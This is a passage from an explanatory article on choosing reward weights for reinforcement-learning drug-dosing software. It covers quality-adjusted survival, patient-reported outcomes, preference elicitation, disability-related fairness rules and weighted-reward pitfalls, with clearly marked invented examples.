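| Middle | 23 × 0.72 | 16.6 |
| High | 24 × 0.55 | 13.2 |

*All figures are invented.*

The middle dose ranks first, but by only 0.56 months, or about 17 days, over the low dose. If the middle dose's utility were below 16/23, or about 0.696, instead of 0.72, the low dose would rank above it.

Real questionnaires may not be precise enough to detect a difference that small. In *Health-related quality of life and its determinants*, a Dutch registry study of kidney cancer, utilities before the cancer progressed had a standard deviation of 0.19. With that much variation and 100 patients at each dose, the standard error of the difference between the low and middle doses would be about 0.58 months, even if researchers knew the survival times exactly. Researchers could therefore rule out the high dose,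 which trails by more than three months, but could not tell which of the other two is better.

### Q-TWiST

To calculate QALYs well, researchers need utility measurements throughout treatment. Q-TWiST, or quality-adjusted time without symptoms or toxicity, needs less data. Analysts split survival into time with side effects (TOX), time without symptoms or side effects (TWiST) and time after relapse (REL), and then give each part one utility:

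$$\text{Q-TWiST} = u_{tox}\,\text{TOX} + u_{twist}\,\text{TWiST} + u_{rel}\,\text{REL}$$

Bernhard and colleagues used this method in a trial of 344 women at high risk of relapse after breast cancer surgery. One group received three cycles of very high-dose chemotherapy over about two months, and the other received seven cycles of standard chemotherapy over about five and a half months. The researchers left out 20 women who never started treatment. They counted a month as TOX if a woman had at least one severe side effect that she could feel. They derived the utilities from patients' ratings of their own health.

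| Average months in the first six years | High-dose | Standard | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With severe side effects (TOX) | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Without symptoms or severe side effects (TWiST) | 47.25 | 44.55 | 0.91 |
| After relapse (REL) | 9.44 | 12.28 | 0.77 |
| Quality-adjusted total | 52.05 | 50.24 | |

For the high-dose group, the calculation is 0.77 × 2.32 + 0.91 × 47.25 + 0.77 × 9.44 = 52.05. The group's advantage of 1.81 months has a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 6.1, so the trial does not establish which treatment was better.

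Weighting by utility hardly changed the comparison. Before weighting, the high-dose group's advantage was 1.86 months of life over the six years. These women had two more months of severe side effects but nearly three fewer months after relapse. Both kinds of month have a utility of 0.77, so the two differences largely offset each other.

The definition of toxicity mattered more. The standard group averaged only 0.32 months of TOX during five and a half months of chemotherapy, so nearly all of that treatment counted as time without side effects. Yet after three months, the group's average score for tiredness had fallen from 76 to 56, on a scale where 100 is best. The utility of 0.77 also came from everyone on chemotherapy, whether or not they had a severe side effect. Applying it to all of treatment would subtract about 0.7 months from the standard group and almost nothing from the high-dose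 group, widening the gap to about 2.5 months.

*Analysis of quality-adjusted survival time without symptoms or toxicity*, a more recent paper on the cancer drug pembrolizumab, uses the same cut-off. It counts only severe side effects as TOX, even though the trial also collected EQ-5D-5L responses.

Analysts can calculate Q-TWiST for a trial that never gave patients a questionnaire, which makes it useful for old records. But they must then take utilities from elsewhere, and *A Q-TWiST analysis comparing panitumumab plus best supportive care (BSC)* acknowledges that the choice may be very arbitrary. *Q-TWiST Analysis of Sacituzumab Govitecan vs. Chemotherapy in Previously Treated Patients*, for example, borrowed values of 0.605 for TOX, 0.715 for TWiST and 0.443 for time after progression. With those values, software would allow about two and a half months of severe side effects to delay progression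 by one month. With the utilities from Bernhard and colleagues, it would allow only one month of side effects for the same delay. Both sets may be reasonable, since the two studies concern different stages of breast cancer, but a developer who borrowed the wrong set would get a very different dosing policy.

### What doctors record and what patients report

Toxicity grades are a good proxy only if clinicians notice and record what patients feel. Massobrio and colleagues tested this with 77 women in Turin. Each woman completed the questionnaire once, right after a clinic visit, and her doctor recorded side effects as usual without seeing her answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the 12 symptoms, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.15.

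For 67.5% of the women, fatigue was reported on the questionnaire but not in the doctor's notes. The figure for vomiting was 13.0%, perhaps because vomiting is easier to notice or because fewer women had it. The doctors' notes covered a month and the questionnaire only a week, so the doctors should have had more to record. But they were recording side effects of the drug, while a woman might also report insomnia she had had for years.

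Other studies have also found large gaps between the symptoms patients report and those doctors record. In *Disagreement between patient‐ and physician‐reported outcomes on symptomatic adverse events*, 67 of 128 bowel cancer patients reported insomnia four weeks after their first cycle of chemotherapy, but doctors recorded it in two. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* cites an analysis of three randomised trials in which doctors under-reported symptoms in 41% to 74% of cases, and severe symptoms in 13% to 50%.

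Huynh-Dagher and colleagues compared 519 questionnaires from outpatients at a French hospital with doctors' grades for five symptoms, and kappa was between 0.23 and 0.43. The doctor, the patient or both called a symptom severe in only 28 of 2,076 assessments, and they disagreed in 27 of those. The overall rate of disagreement about severe symptoms was therefore low because such symptoms were very rare. Doctors did not always give the lower grade. They rated most of the patients' moderate nausea as milder, but patients gave lower grades for most of the nerve damage that doctors considered moderate.

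Patients' reports may also show the effect of the dose better than doctors' records do. In *Use of patient-reported outcomes (PRO) data to complement exposure–response analysis* (2023), Xia, Booth and colleagues, a team that included FDA staff, reanalysed data on a cancer pill that the agency had already approved. In the original review of 750 patients, doctors had recorded more diarrhoea at higher exposures to the drug (p = 0.004). The new analysis covered 120 of these patients, who had also answered a PRO-CTCAE question about diarrhoea. They all took the same dose, but their exposure varied elevenfold. In this smaller group, exposure was not significantly related to diarrhoea in doctors' records (p = 0.49), but it was significantly related to patients' reports of frequent or almost constant diarrhoea (p = 0.028).

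The slopes of the fitted curves help to explain this. An extra 10,000 nM·h of exposure raised the odds of diarrhoea in the doctors' records by about 24% in the full group and 28% in the smaller one. The relation was similar in both groups, but 120 patients were too few to detect it. In the patients' reports, the same increase multiplied the odds by about 2.5.

The method may explain part of the contrast. Xia and colleagues counted any diarrhoea that doctors recorded but only frequent diarrhoea from patients, who also reported more often. The two slopes are only 1.2 standard errors apart in a rough comparison that treats them as independent, so chance could explain the difference. The analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, is a good reason to collect patient-reported outcomes in small dose-finding trials, but it covers only one symptom and one drug.

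### Tumour growth as a substitute

Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. It would be a useful proxy for quality of life if patients whose tumours stayed under control also felt better. Kovic, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate Outcome for Health-Related Quality of Life*, looked for this relation in 38 randomised trials with 13,979 patients. They compared each trial's gain in progression-free survival with its change in quality of life on a scale from 0 to 100. For overall quality of life, the slope was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.52, which includes zero. The new treatments delayed progression by only 1.9 months on average, so even a real relation would have been hard to detect.

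*Analysis of phase III clinical trials in metastatic NSCLC* suggests some connection between progression-free survival and quality of life. The new treatment improved progression-free survival in 60 of 81 lung cancer trials. Quality of life also improved in 26 of those 60, compared with four of the other 21. In the remaining 34 of the 60 trials, a developer who used progression as a proxy for quality of life would have assumed a benefit that patients did not report. Quality of life was worse with the new treatment in three of the 81 trials, and most trials found no clear difference.

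Individual patients vary even more. Nguyen and colleagues compared scans with QLQ-C30 scores in 74 people in early drug trials. Of the 54 whose tumours had shrunk or stayed stable, 18 reported a drop of at least 10 points in overall health. Of the 20 whose cancer had progressed, 10 reported that their health was stable or better. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper elsewhere counts only 20 patients with a drop of that size, too few to fit both figures.

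Progression seems to make people feel worse. In the Dutch kidney cancer registry, average utility was 0.75 before progression and 0.66 afterwards. That is compatible with the weak relation across trials, because a short delay in progression adds little. Delaying that fall of 0.09 by 1.9 months adds about 0.17 quality-adjusted months, or five days. Side effects that lowered a patient's utility by just 0.02 over nine months of treatment would cancel that gain.

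### Missing, shifting and late answers

Most of the records a learning system uses may contain no questionnaires. *Patient and public involvement and engagement* cites a review in which only 5.3% of dose-finding cancer trials included PROs, and records of ordinary care are unlikely to be more complete. Some hospitals have started to collect the data themselves. The French hospital introduced an online programme in 2017 and offers it to everyone who has outpatient chemotherapy. For older records, developers can estimate quality of life from side effects and relapses, as in Q-TWiST. But this gives every patient in the same health state the same utility, so the software cannot learn which patients mind a side effect most.

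Where hospitals and trials do use questionnaires, the patients who do not answer are often the sickest. In the panitumumab trial, the number of completed EQ-5D forms fell from 189 to 62 between weeks 4 and 16 in the drug group, and from 129 to 7 in the comparison group. Deaths explain only part of this drop. In the comparison group, 164 patients were alive at week 8, but only 47 completed the form. The form was scheduled only during treatment and at one later visit, so it missed most of the time after treatment stopped. A dose that made people too ill to reply could therefore appear to produce mostly good scores.

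Researchers usually handle these gaps with a statistical model. Bernhard and colleagues assumed that answers were "missing at random", meaning that the recorded data, including a patient's earlier scores, account for why an answer is missing. The assumption fails if a woman skips the form because she has suddenly become worse. Another approach is to treat a missing score as a warning sign. *The Relationship Between Health-Related Quality of Life and Overall Survival* grouped kidney cancer patients who had no score with those whose scores had worsened, and found that this combined group had a higher risk of death than patients with stable or improved scores.

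Analysts can also check how low the missing scores would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that only three-quarters of patients on the middle dose answered, with an average utility of 0.72, while everyone on the low dose answered. If the patients who didn't answer had an average utility of 0.60, the true average for the middle dose would be 0.69. The middle dose would then give 15.9 quality-adjusted months, fewer than the low dose.

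People also adapt to illness, a change researchers call response shift. They may get used to a symptom or compare themselves with sicker patients, and then give the same condition a better score. In the breast cancer trial, average coping scores rose from about 60 at the start to 78 in the standard group and 83 in the high-dose group after 18 months. Some of this must be real recovery, because the first questionnaire came soon after surgery, but adaptation probably explains some of it too. Software that compared early scores with late ones could count improvement that came with time as an effect of the later doses.

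Comparing randomised groups at the same point in treatment removes the part of this effect that both groups share. The comparison is still distorted if a harsher treatment changes people's standards more. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that women who finished the high-dose course may have felt relief and a sense of accomplishment, which could have raised their scores. Some researchers ask patients to rate their earlier health again by their present standards, although memory can distort the answers. Answers about how often something happened probably shift less than answers about overall health. A learning system's state should at least include the time since treatment began.

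Finally, reports can arrive too slowly to guide individual doses. An insulin pump that adjusts every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions in a week, and a sepsis system with four-hour steps makes 42, so a weekly questionnaire cannot show which of them helped. By contrast, a patient who has chemotherapy every three weeks can send three weekly reports between doses. The timing of reports still matters, and patients in the French programme answer two days before and two days after each infusion, with an alert to staff if a side effect is severe. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* describes a randomised trial in which patients who reported symptoms electronically every week, with automatic alerts to clinicians, had better quality of life after six months than patients with standard care.

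In faster systems, the pump can keep responding to glucose from minute to minute, while the patient's reports help set the target over weeks or months.

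## Setting the weights, and whose preferences they express

A symptom questionnaire records how tired a patient is, but not how much survival the patient would give up to be less tired. Dosing software also needs that rate of exchange. Any objective that includes both survival and comfort implies such a rate, even if nobody chose it. Health economists ask people for the rate directly, in interviews and surveys. Statisticians have also tried to infer it from attitude questionnaires and doctors' past treatment choices.

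### Asking people to trade

In a time trade-off, the interviewer describes a health state and asks whether the person would rather live in it for ten years or live in full health for a shorter time. The interviewer changes the shorter time until the person finds the two equally good. If someone is indifferent between 10 years in the state and 7 years in full health, the two lives must have the same value:

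$$10 \times u = 7 \times 1, \qquad u = 0.7$$

To value a state that seems worse than being dead, interviewers can ask people to imagine 10 years of full health before it. Someone who considers 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in the state as good as 6 healthy years alone gives the state a utility of (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4.

The calculation assumes that every year counts equally. But a parent whose youngest child leaves school in nine years may refuse to go below nine years, however unpleasant the state, and the answer then measures the value of those years.

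The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person can stay in the health state for certain or take an imaginary treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills at once. With full health at 1 and death at 0, the gamble is worth *p* on average, so the state's utility is the value of *p* that makes the person indifferent between the two options. Someone who would accept the treatment only if it worked at least 85% of the time gives the state a utility of 0.85.

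The same person can easily give a health state 0.85 in the gamble and 0.7 in the time trade-off. Most people dislike a risk of immediate death, which raises scores in the gamble, and many care less about distant years, which lowers scores in the time trade-off. A developer who used gamble utilities would therefore tend to get a policy that favours survival. The utilities for all the states in one objective should at least come from the same method.

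A discrete choice experiment asks for simpler answers. People see pairs of imaginary treatments that differ in several ways, such as survival and the risk of numb hands, and pick one from each pair. Analysts usually assume that each treatment has a value *V*, which is a weighted sum of its features, and that the chance of choosing A over B is:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

They then find the weights that best fit the choices. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.10 for each extra month of life and −0.025 for each percentage point of risk of lasting numbness (both invented). One month is worth four percentage points of risk. A treatment that adds four months and ten points of risk has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so about 54% of people would be expected to choose it.

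Careless answers shrink all the weights by the same proportion, so analysts rely on the ratios between them. These ratios are enough for a weighted reward, but a QALY calculation also needs a fixed point for death, which the experiment supplies only if its choices include length of life.

These experiments cover only the features that researchers put into them. Doane, Boeri and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences for attributes of oral antipsychotic treatments*, studied efficacy, weight gain and sedation among people with schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder. A patient whose main worry was a tremor would need different questions. Some of the team worked for Alkermes, a drug company.

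### Learning weights from patients' answers

Few patients could choose sensible weights for a formula if a doctor simply asked for them. Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, used a questionnaire instead and treated the preference as a hidden quantity behind the answers. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) go through the method in their lecture notes *Precision Medicine*. Each patient has a preference *h*, which the software turns into a weight between 0 and 1:

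$$U = \Phi(h)\,y + \left[1-\Phi(h)\right]z$$

Here *y* is symptom relief and *z* is freedom from side effects, both scored so that higher is better. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A patient with *h* = 0 weighs the two equally. With *h* = 1, the weight on relief is 0.84, so relief counts 5.3 times as much as side effects.

A statistical model estimates *h* from yes-or-no answers, and separate models predict *y* and *z* for each treatment. In a hypothetical case where higher scores are better, drug A scores 0.6 for relief and 0.3 for side effects, while drug B scores 0.4 for relief and 0.6 for side effects. Drug A is better only if the weight on relief is above 0.6, so the patient with *h* = 0 should get drug B and the patient with *h* = 1 should get drug A.

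Butler and colleagues tried this with data from a large American trial of schizophrenia drugs. They used nine questions from a ten-question survey of patients' attitudes to medication. Newer antipsychotics tended to do better on symptoms, and an older drug, perphenazine, on side effects. The rule that combined symptoms and side effects gave recommendations in between.

The weights only partly reflect each patient's preferences. The survey has no question about how many points of symptom relief would make up for a side effect. The analyst can rank patients by their answers, but has to assume how preferences are distributed across the population to turn those ranks into weights. Under a standard normal distribution, the median patient gets a weight of exactly 0.5 regardless of patients' actual preferences, and the trade-off that 0.5 represents changes whenever the analyst rescales the symptom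 score. Patients may also dislike medication for reasons other than side effects, such as stigma or cost.

Preferences can also change during treatment. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, give the example of a student with epilepsy who accepts more seizures, and so gives up driving, to think clearly in class. After moving to the suburbs, the student wants to drive and reverses the choice. Their method uses a new questionnaire at each stage of treatment and allows more than two treatments. It works backwards from the last stage and produces a decision tree that a doctor can read.

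In simulations with one decision, two treatments and 300 patients, Zhong and Wang's method found the best treatment for 87% of patients, compared with 71% for the method of Butler and colleagues. The setup favoured the new method because the true best rule was itself a small decision tree. With two decisions and 1,000 patients, the new method chose the best treatment at both decisions for about 91% of patients when the true rule was a tree and about 82% when it was not. Zhong and Wang also generated the questionnaire answers from the kind of model their software assumes, and they have not yet used data from real patients.

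Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) partly address the problem of arbitrary weights in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. They designed their method around a trial of treatments for chronic low back pain, with at least 600 planned participants. Patients answer 12 choice questions, rank three outcomes and later rate their satisfaction with treatment from one to seven. The satisfaction rating connects the weights to results the patient has experienced. If two patients have the same improvement in pain and no improvement in daily activity, but only one is satisfied, the software can infer that they weigh the two outcomes differently.

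The method also tracks uncertainty about each patient's weights. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a patient puts a weight of 0.6 on pain and 0.4 on function, and a 40% chance that the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Treatment A scores 8 for pain and 4 for function, and treatment B scores 5 and 6.5.

| Treatment | Value if the weight on pain is 0.6 | Value if it is 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
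| B | 5.6 | 6.35 | 5.9 |

*All figures are invented.*

Software that maximises the average chooses B, as does software that guards against the worst plausible case. Software that picks the treatment most likely to be this patient's favourite chooses A. Zitovsky and colleagues provide all three rules and limits on how much value the cautious rules can lose. The tests so far use simulated patients modelled on the trial, and the limits hold only if the preference model is right.

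### Learning weights from doctors' choices

Most medical records contain no preference questionnaire, but they all record doctors' decisions. In *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017) assume that doctors try to do what is best by each patient's own values and usually succeed. Software can then infer those values from the doctors' prescriptions. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the usual task of learning behaviour from a reward.

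In the simplest version, one weight ω applies to every patient, and doctors choose the best treatment with probability ρ. For each candidate weight, the software works out which treatment would have been best for each patient and counts how often the doctors chose it. If they agree in *m* of *n* decisions, the likelihood of the records is:

$$\rho^{m}(1-\rho)^{n-m}$$

Suppose a weight of 0.3 on symptom relief explains 65 of 100 decisions made by doctors, and a weight of 0.6 explains 80 (invented figures). The software selects 0.6 and counts the doctors as right 80% of the time.

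Luckett and colleagues applied the method to bipolar disorder, in which antidepressants may relieve depression but can also set off mania. The published version of *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* estimates from past records that every learned rule improved both depression and mania scores over ordinary care. The clearest pattern made medical sense: patients with a history of substance abuse did badly on antidepressants, and the rules tended not to prescribe the drugs to them.

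One of the published rules shows the danger. It recommends an antidepressant when this sum is zero or more:

$$0.032 - 0.001\,(\text{age}) - 0.646\,(\text{substance abuse}) - 0.007\,(\text{mood elevation}) + 0.007\,(\text{insured}) + 0.129\,(\text{white})$$

For an insured 60-year-old with no history of substance abuse and a mood elevation score of zero, these rounded figures sum to 0.108 if the patient is white and −0.021 otherwise, so race alone decides the prescription. The researchers had included race and insurance because both helped predict who received antidepressants. The difference might reflect unequal care, chance or something else missing from the records, and it's a poor reason to treat two people differently.

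The more flexible version lets the weight ω depend on a patient's recorded characteristics too. Luckett and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that it varied (p < 0.001) and interpreted this as differences in what patients want. But the data record only what doctors did. If doctors are more cautious with uninsured patients, the estimated weights will make uninsured patients appear more afraid of side effects.

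Doctors' random mistakes are manageable because the model allows for them and more records average them out. In simulations with 100 patients and a true weight of 0.25, the estimate averaged 0.25 when doctors were right 80% of the time and 0.34 when they were right only 60% of the time. With 500 patients, it averaged 0.25 even at 60% accuracy.

Averaging over many doctors does not remove a mistake they all make. Studies of patient questionnaires have found that doctors miss much of the fatigue that patients report. If doctors notice only half of it, they will prescribe as though fatigue mattered half as much. Software that learns from their prescriptions and patients' own reports will then give fatigue half its proper weight. Doctors will also appear to act in their patients' interests nearly always, because the software inferred those interests from what the doctors did. The bipolar study's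 estimate of overall improvement has the same weakness, because it uses weights learned from the doctors.

Inverse reinforcement learning is safer as a check on a finished policy. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024) uses it this way, to find the weighted sum of outcomes that a treatment policy comes closest to maximising. A hospital could show patients these weights and ask whether they agree.

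### Whose preferences should count

Decisions about public spending usually use utilities from the general public, as in the British EQ-5D table. Taxpayers fund the care, and most of them don't yet know which illnesses they will get, so they have no reason to favour one group of patients. But they have to imagine the health states. People who picture life with a stoma bag or a wheelchair tend to concentrate on what they would lose, and they often give lower ratings than people who live that way.

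Patients with the condition know what it is like, but they have also adapted to it, which complicates the use of their ratings. If people with numb hands rate their lives at 0.9 out of 1, a lower dose that prevents numbness can add at most 0.1. That value is accurate if adaptation makes the loss smaller, but too low if adaptation only makes people stop noticing it. Philosophers disagree about this, but a developer can at least run the calculation with both sets of ratings.

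The individual patient has the best claim to set the weights for a choice between doses, because only that patient will live with the result. One patient might rate the three doses at 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, where the average ratings were 0.80, 0.72 and 0.55.

| Dose | Survival | Quality-adjusted months, average ratings | Quality-adjusted months, this patient's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 months | 16.0 | 16.0 |
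| Middle | 23 months | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| High | 24 months | 13.2 | 9.6 |

*All figures are invented.*

The middle dose scores best on the average ratings, but this patient should get the low one. By the patient's own values, the middle dose would mean losing about one quality-adjusted month. The argument from public funding is weak here because the doses may cost the same and nobody else's treatment depends on the choice.

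Asking each patient about their preferences takes time and money. In 1994, *A Method for Estimating the Cost-Effectiveness of Incorporating Patient Preferences* assessed whether this was worthwhile for mild high blood pressure, using utilities from 37 patients. Individual assessment cost $48,565 per QALY gained, which compared well with other treatments that doctors actively promoted. The benefit comes entirely from patients whose own ratings would change the decision, so it should be larger where side effects are severe and opinions differ.

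Online tools have probably made preferences easier to collect since then. Wezenberg, Bouws and colleagues (2026), in *Antipsychotic Medication Preferences*, drew on a free Dutch decision aid whose 30 questions cover the effects people want, the side effects they want to avoid and how they prefer to take the drug. Generative AI could also collect preferences in conversation. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, see potential in this but warn that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy. If patients are misled about side effects, the preferences they give are a bad basis for choosing a dose.

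Clinicians are the easiest group to consult. They have seen many patients on each dose, they understand the questions, and statisticians who design dose-finding trials often ask them for utilities. Their experience makes them good judges of how likely a side effect is, but gives them less authority on how bad it is to live with.

One workable compromise is to start with ratings from patients who have the condition and replace them as the individual's answers come in. Another is to prepare several treatment rules in advance. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* suggests getting several sets of weights from clinicians or a patient survey, learning a rule for each set, and giving each patient the rule whose weights are closest to their own.

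### Disability and the value of a year

Multiplying time by utility gives less value to an extra year of life for a disabled person than for someone in full health, which many disabled people find offensive. If a permanent disability has a utility of 0.6, a treatment that extends life by one year produces 0.6 QALYs for a person with that disability and 1 QALY for someone in full health. Suppose the treatment costs $60,000 and an insurer pays up to $80,000 per QALY (invented figures). The treatment costs $100,000 per QALY for the disabled person and $60,000 per QALY for the person in full health, so the insurer pays only for the latter.

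The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, because someone who has already had the bad luck to become disabled then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment as a result. Peter Singer and colleagues replied that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose to save the lives with the most to gain. That may be a prudent choice, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, since people can accept that a rule maximises total benefit and still think that each person has an equal claim to stay alive.

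Others have defended the method by arguing that the fault lies in the ratings. If the public exaggerates how bad disability is, they say, economists should use disabled people's own ratings, which are usually higher. This helps, but if life with a disability is rated a full 1, the method gives no value to relieving it, and disabled people lose their claim to treatment that would do so.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses the value of drugs, tries to avoid both problems by also reporting a measure called equal value of life years gained. It gives every added year the same value, whoever lives it, and still counts improvements in quality during the years a person would have lived anyway. This works well as a safeguard when insurers compare groups of patients. It would be a poor objective for dosing because it ignores how a patient feels during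 the added time, so the high dose in the example would get full credit for an extra month spent in misery.

American regulators and lawmakers have largely sided with the critics. In 1992, the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration Medicaid services, partly because the ranking relied on judgements that life with a disability was worth less. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

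In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services added a rule on value assessment under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. It covers organisations that receive the department's funds, including nearly all hospitals. These organisations may not use any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny someone care or give them an unequal opportunity to receive it. As worded, the rule allows QALYs in research and in other uses that do not discount a disabled person's added years.

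The rule took effect in July 2024. A group of states led by Texas sued that September, mainly over its treatment of gender dysphoria and of care outside institutions. The value assessment provision was still in force in mid-2025, but the lawsuit or a later revision could change it, so a hospital should check the current text. A separate 2024 rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. The bipolar rule with a term for being white would be an obvious candidate for this review.

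### One patient or several

Choosing a dose for one person avoids the worst of this problem because nobody compares the patient's life with anyone else's, and a treatment's side effects are a legitimate reason to prefer less of it. Many people who reject QALYs for rationing could accept the same calculation when it summarizes one patient's own priorities.

The separation is not complete, however, because of how the software combines a disability with a side effect. Public value sets for the EQ-5D usually subtract an amount for each health problem. Suppose a patient in the three-dose example also has a disability that lowers the utility of every dose by 0.30. The table compares this with a disability that multiplies each utility by 0.6.

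| Dose | No disability | Disability subtracts 0.30 | Disability multiplies by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.0 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Middle | 16.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| High | 13.2 | 6.0 | 7.9 |

*Quality-adjusted months. All figures are invented.*

With subtraction, the software switches the disabled patient to the low dose, which gives three fewer months of life than the dose it would select for anyone else. The side effects are no worse for this patient, but the software assigns a lower value to the extra months, which is close to what the Section 504 rule prohibits. With multiplication, the ranking stays the same.

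A developer can prevent the switch by measuring utility against the patient's usual health, so that 1 means life as it was before the drug. In a time trade-off, the interviewer would ask how many years of that life would be as good as ten years with the side effects. The disability then affects the choice of dose only if it changes how the drug feels to the patient. For example, numb hands might be worse for someone who reads braille.

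Dosing becomes an allocation problem again whenever one person's dose affects another's care, for instance when a drug is in short supply or an intensive care unit has one free bed. A hospital that uses the same scores for those decisions is comparing people with one another, and it needs a separate rule that the public can examine.

### When people disagree about the weights

Sometimes no single set of weights will satisfy everyone. A patient may be unable to answer while relatives disagree, or a hospital's ethics committee may be split. One approach treats the disagreement as moral uncertainty and gives each moral view a probability, called a credence, instead of choosing one view. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) brought this idea from philosophy into RL.

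Adding up the views' scores, weighted by credence, fails when the scores use different units. Suppose a committee gives a credence of 0.5 to each of two views, one that counts only months of survival and one that counts only health utility. The sums for the low, middle and high doses are 10.4, 11.9 and 12.3. The high dose has the highest sum only because survival in months is a larger number than health utility, and measuring survival in years would change the result.

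Ecoffet and Lehman therefore have the views vote on each action. In their version called variance voting, the software first puts every view's scores on a common scale:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

*C*ᵢ is the credence in view *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the value that view gives to action *a*, μᵢ is the average of those values over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely they vary. The formula gives −0.16 for the low dose, 0.34 for the middle and −0.18 for the high. The middle dose scores highest for any credence in the survival view between about 30% and 73%, so a committee that could not agree on an exact credence might still agree on a dose.

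In the other version, Nash voting, each view has a limited number of votes for the whole series of decisions, and the software learns how to use them. This can rule out compromise, because an action that is not the top choice under any view may never win. In this example, that action is the middle dose. Variance voting allows more compromise but is more sensitive to irrelevant options, since adding a dose that nobody would choose changes the averages and the spread. Somebody still has to set the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest leaving this to the designer or surveying the people affected, which again raises the question of whose preferences count.

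They tested both versions in small grid worlds on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses a case closer to medicine, involving insulin, although the dilemma is about theft. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin and can either wait two hours for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits, he has a 16% chance of survival. If he takes the insulin at once, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 30% chance that exactly one dies and a 10% chance that both die. Stealing therefore lowers the expected number of deaths from 0.84 to 0.5, but it breaks a rule against theft.

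For each possible outcome, their software checks whether someone looking back could fairly complain that the choice broke a moral principle and that another choice had been less likely to break it. It then picks the plan with the smallest chance of leading to such a complaint, rather than adding the judgements together. Stakeholders can rank some principles above others or give them equal rank.

Neither team tried its method on drug dosing. Looking back for complaints would suit dosing quite well, because a patient with permanently numb hands may reasonably ask whether a lower dose would have made that less likely. But in the three-dose example, the family of a patient who died early on the low dose could ask the same about a higher dose, and the hospital would still have to decide which complaint ranks higher.

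## Writing one weighted reward

Most developers neither hold a vote nor rank complaints. They turn all the outcomes into one number by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results, a step that computer scientists call scalarisation. The reward after decision *t* is then:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t}$$

Here *x*ᵢ,ₜ is the value of outcome *i* after that decision, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Benefits get positive weights and harms get negative ones. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every total without changing the ranking of doses.

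The formula is popular because standard RL methods need a single number after each decision, and a weighted sum is easy to compute, explain and change. It cannot select some reasonable compromises under any weights, but much of the trouble in published designs comes from more ordinary choices about how to handle units, timing and death.

### Units and scales

Suppose a full dose shrinks a tumour by 30% and lowers the patient's wellbeing by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A half dose shrinks it by 20% and lowers wellbeing by 0.5 points. With a weight of 1 on each outcome, the full dose scores 30 − 2 = 28 and the half dose scores 20 − 0.5 = 19.5, so the software chooses the full dose.

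The hospital then switches to a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100. The same two losses of wellbeing become 20 and 5 points. The scores become 10 and 15, so the software chooses the half dose. (All these figures are invented.) The weights in the program are still 1 and 1, but wellbeing now counts ten times as much. To keep the old trade-off, someone would have to notice the change and reduce the weight on wellbeing to 0.1.

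Developers often guard against this by putting every outcome on a common scale, with the worst value at 0 and the best at 100. This removes the units, but the effect of each weight then depends on where its scale begins and ends. If the tumour scale runs from death to remission and the side-effect scale runs from moderate nausea to no symptoms, equal weights treat moderate nausea as being as bad as death. Some developers take the ends from the best and worst values in their data, so retraining the software on another hospital's records can change the trade-off without anyone intending it. A patient or doctor who is asked for weights needs to know what the ends of each scale stand for.

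### When the reward arrives

The software can receive a reward after every decision, once at the end, or both. A term awarded every cycle can add more to the total when there are more cycles. In a hypothetical design, the software earns up to 1 point for comfort in each cycle and 6 points for survival at the end. Over six cycles, comfort and survival can each contribute 6 points. If doctors extend the treatment to twelve cycles, comfort can contribute 12 points and survival still only 6.

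Discounting shifts the balance further toward comfort. With a discount factor of 0.9 and twelve cycles, comfort can contribute about 7.2 points, valued at the first decision, while the 6 points for survival shrink to about 1.9. A developer who wanted the two to count equally would have let comfort count for nearly four times as much as survival.

### A number for death

Death ends the series of rewards, which lowers the total only if the rewards the patient would otherwise have received add up to more than zero. If severe side effects subtract 2 points a month, a patient who would live with them for 24 months would total −48. If the penalty for death is −40, the software scores immediate death above those two years of life. The penalty therefore has to be larger than the greatest net loss a living patient could accumulate, unless the designer intends to rate some lives as worse than death.

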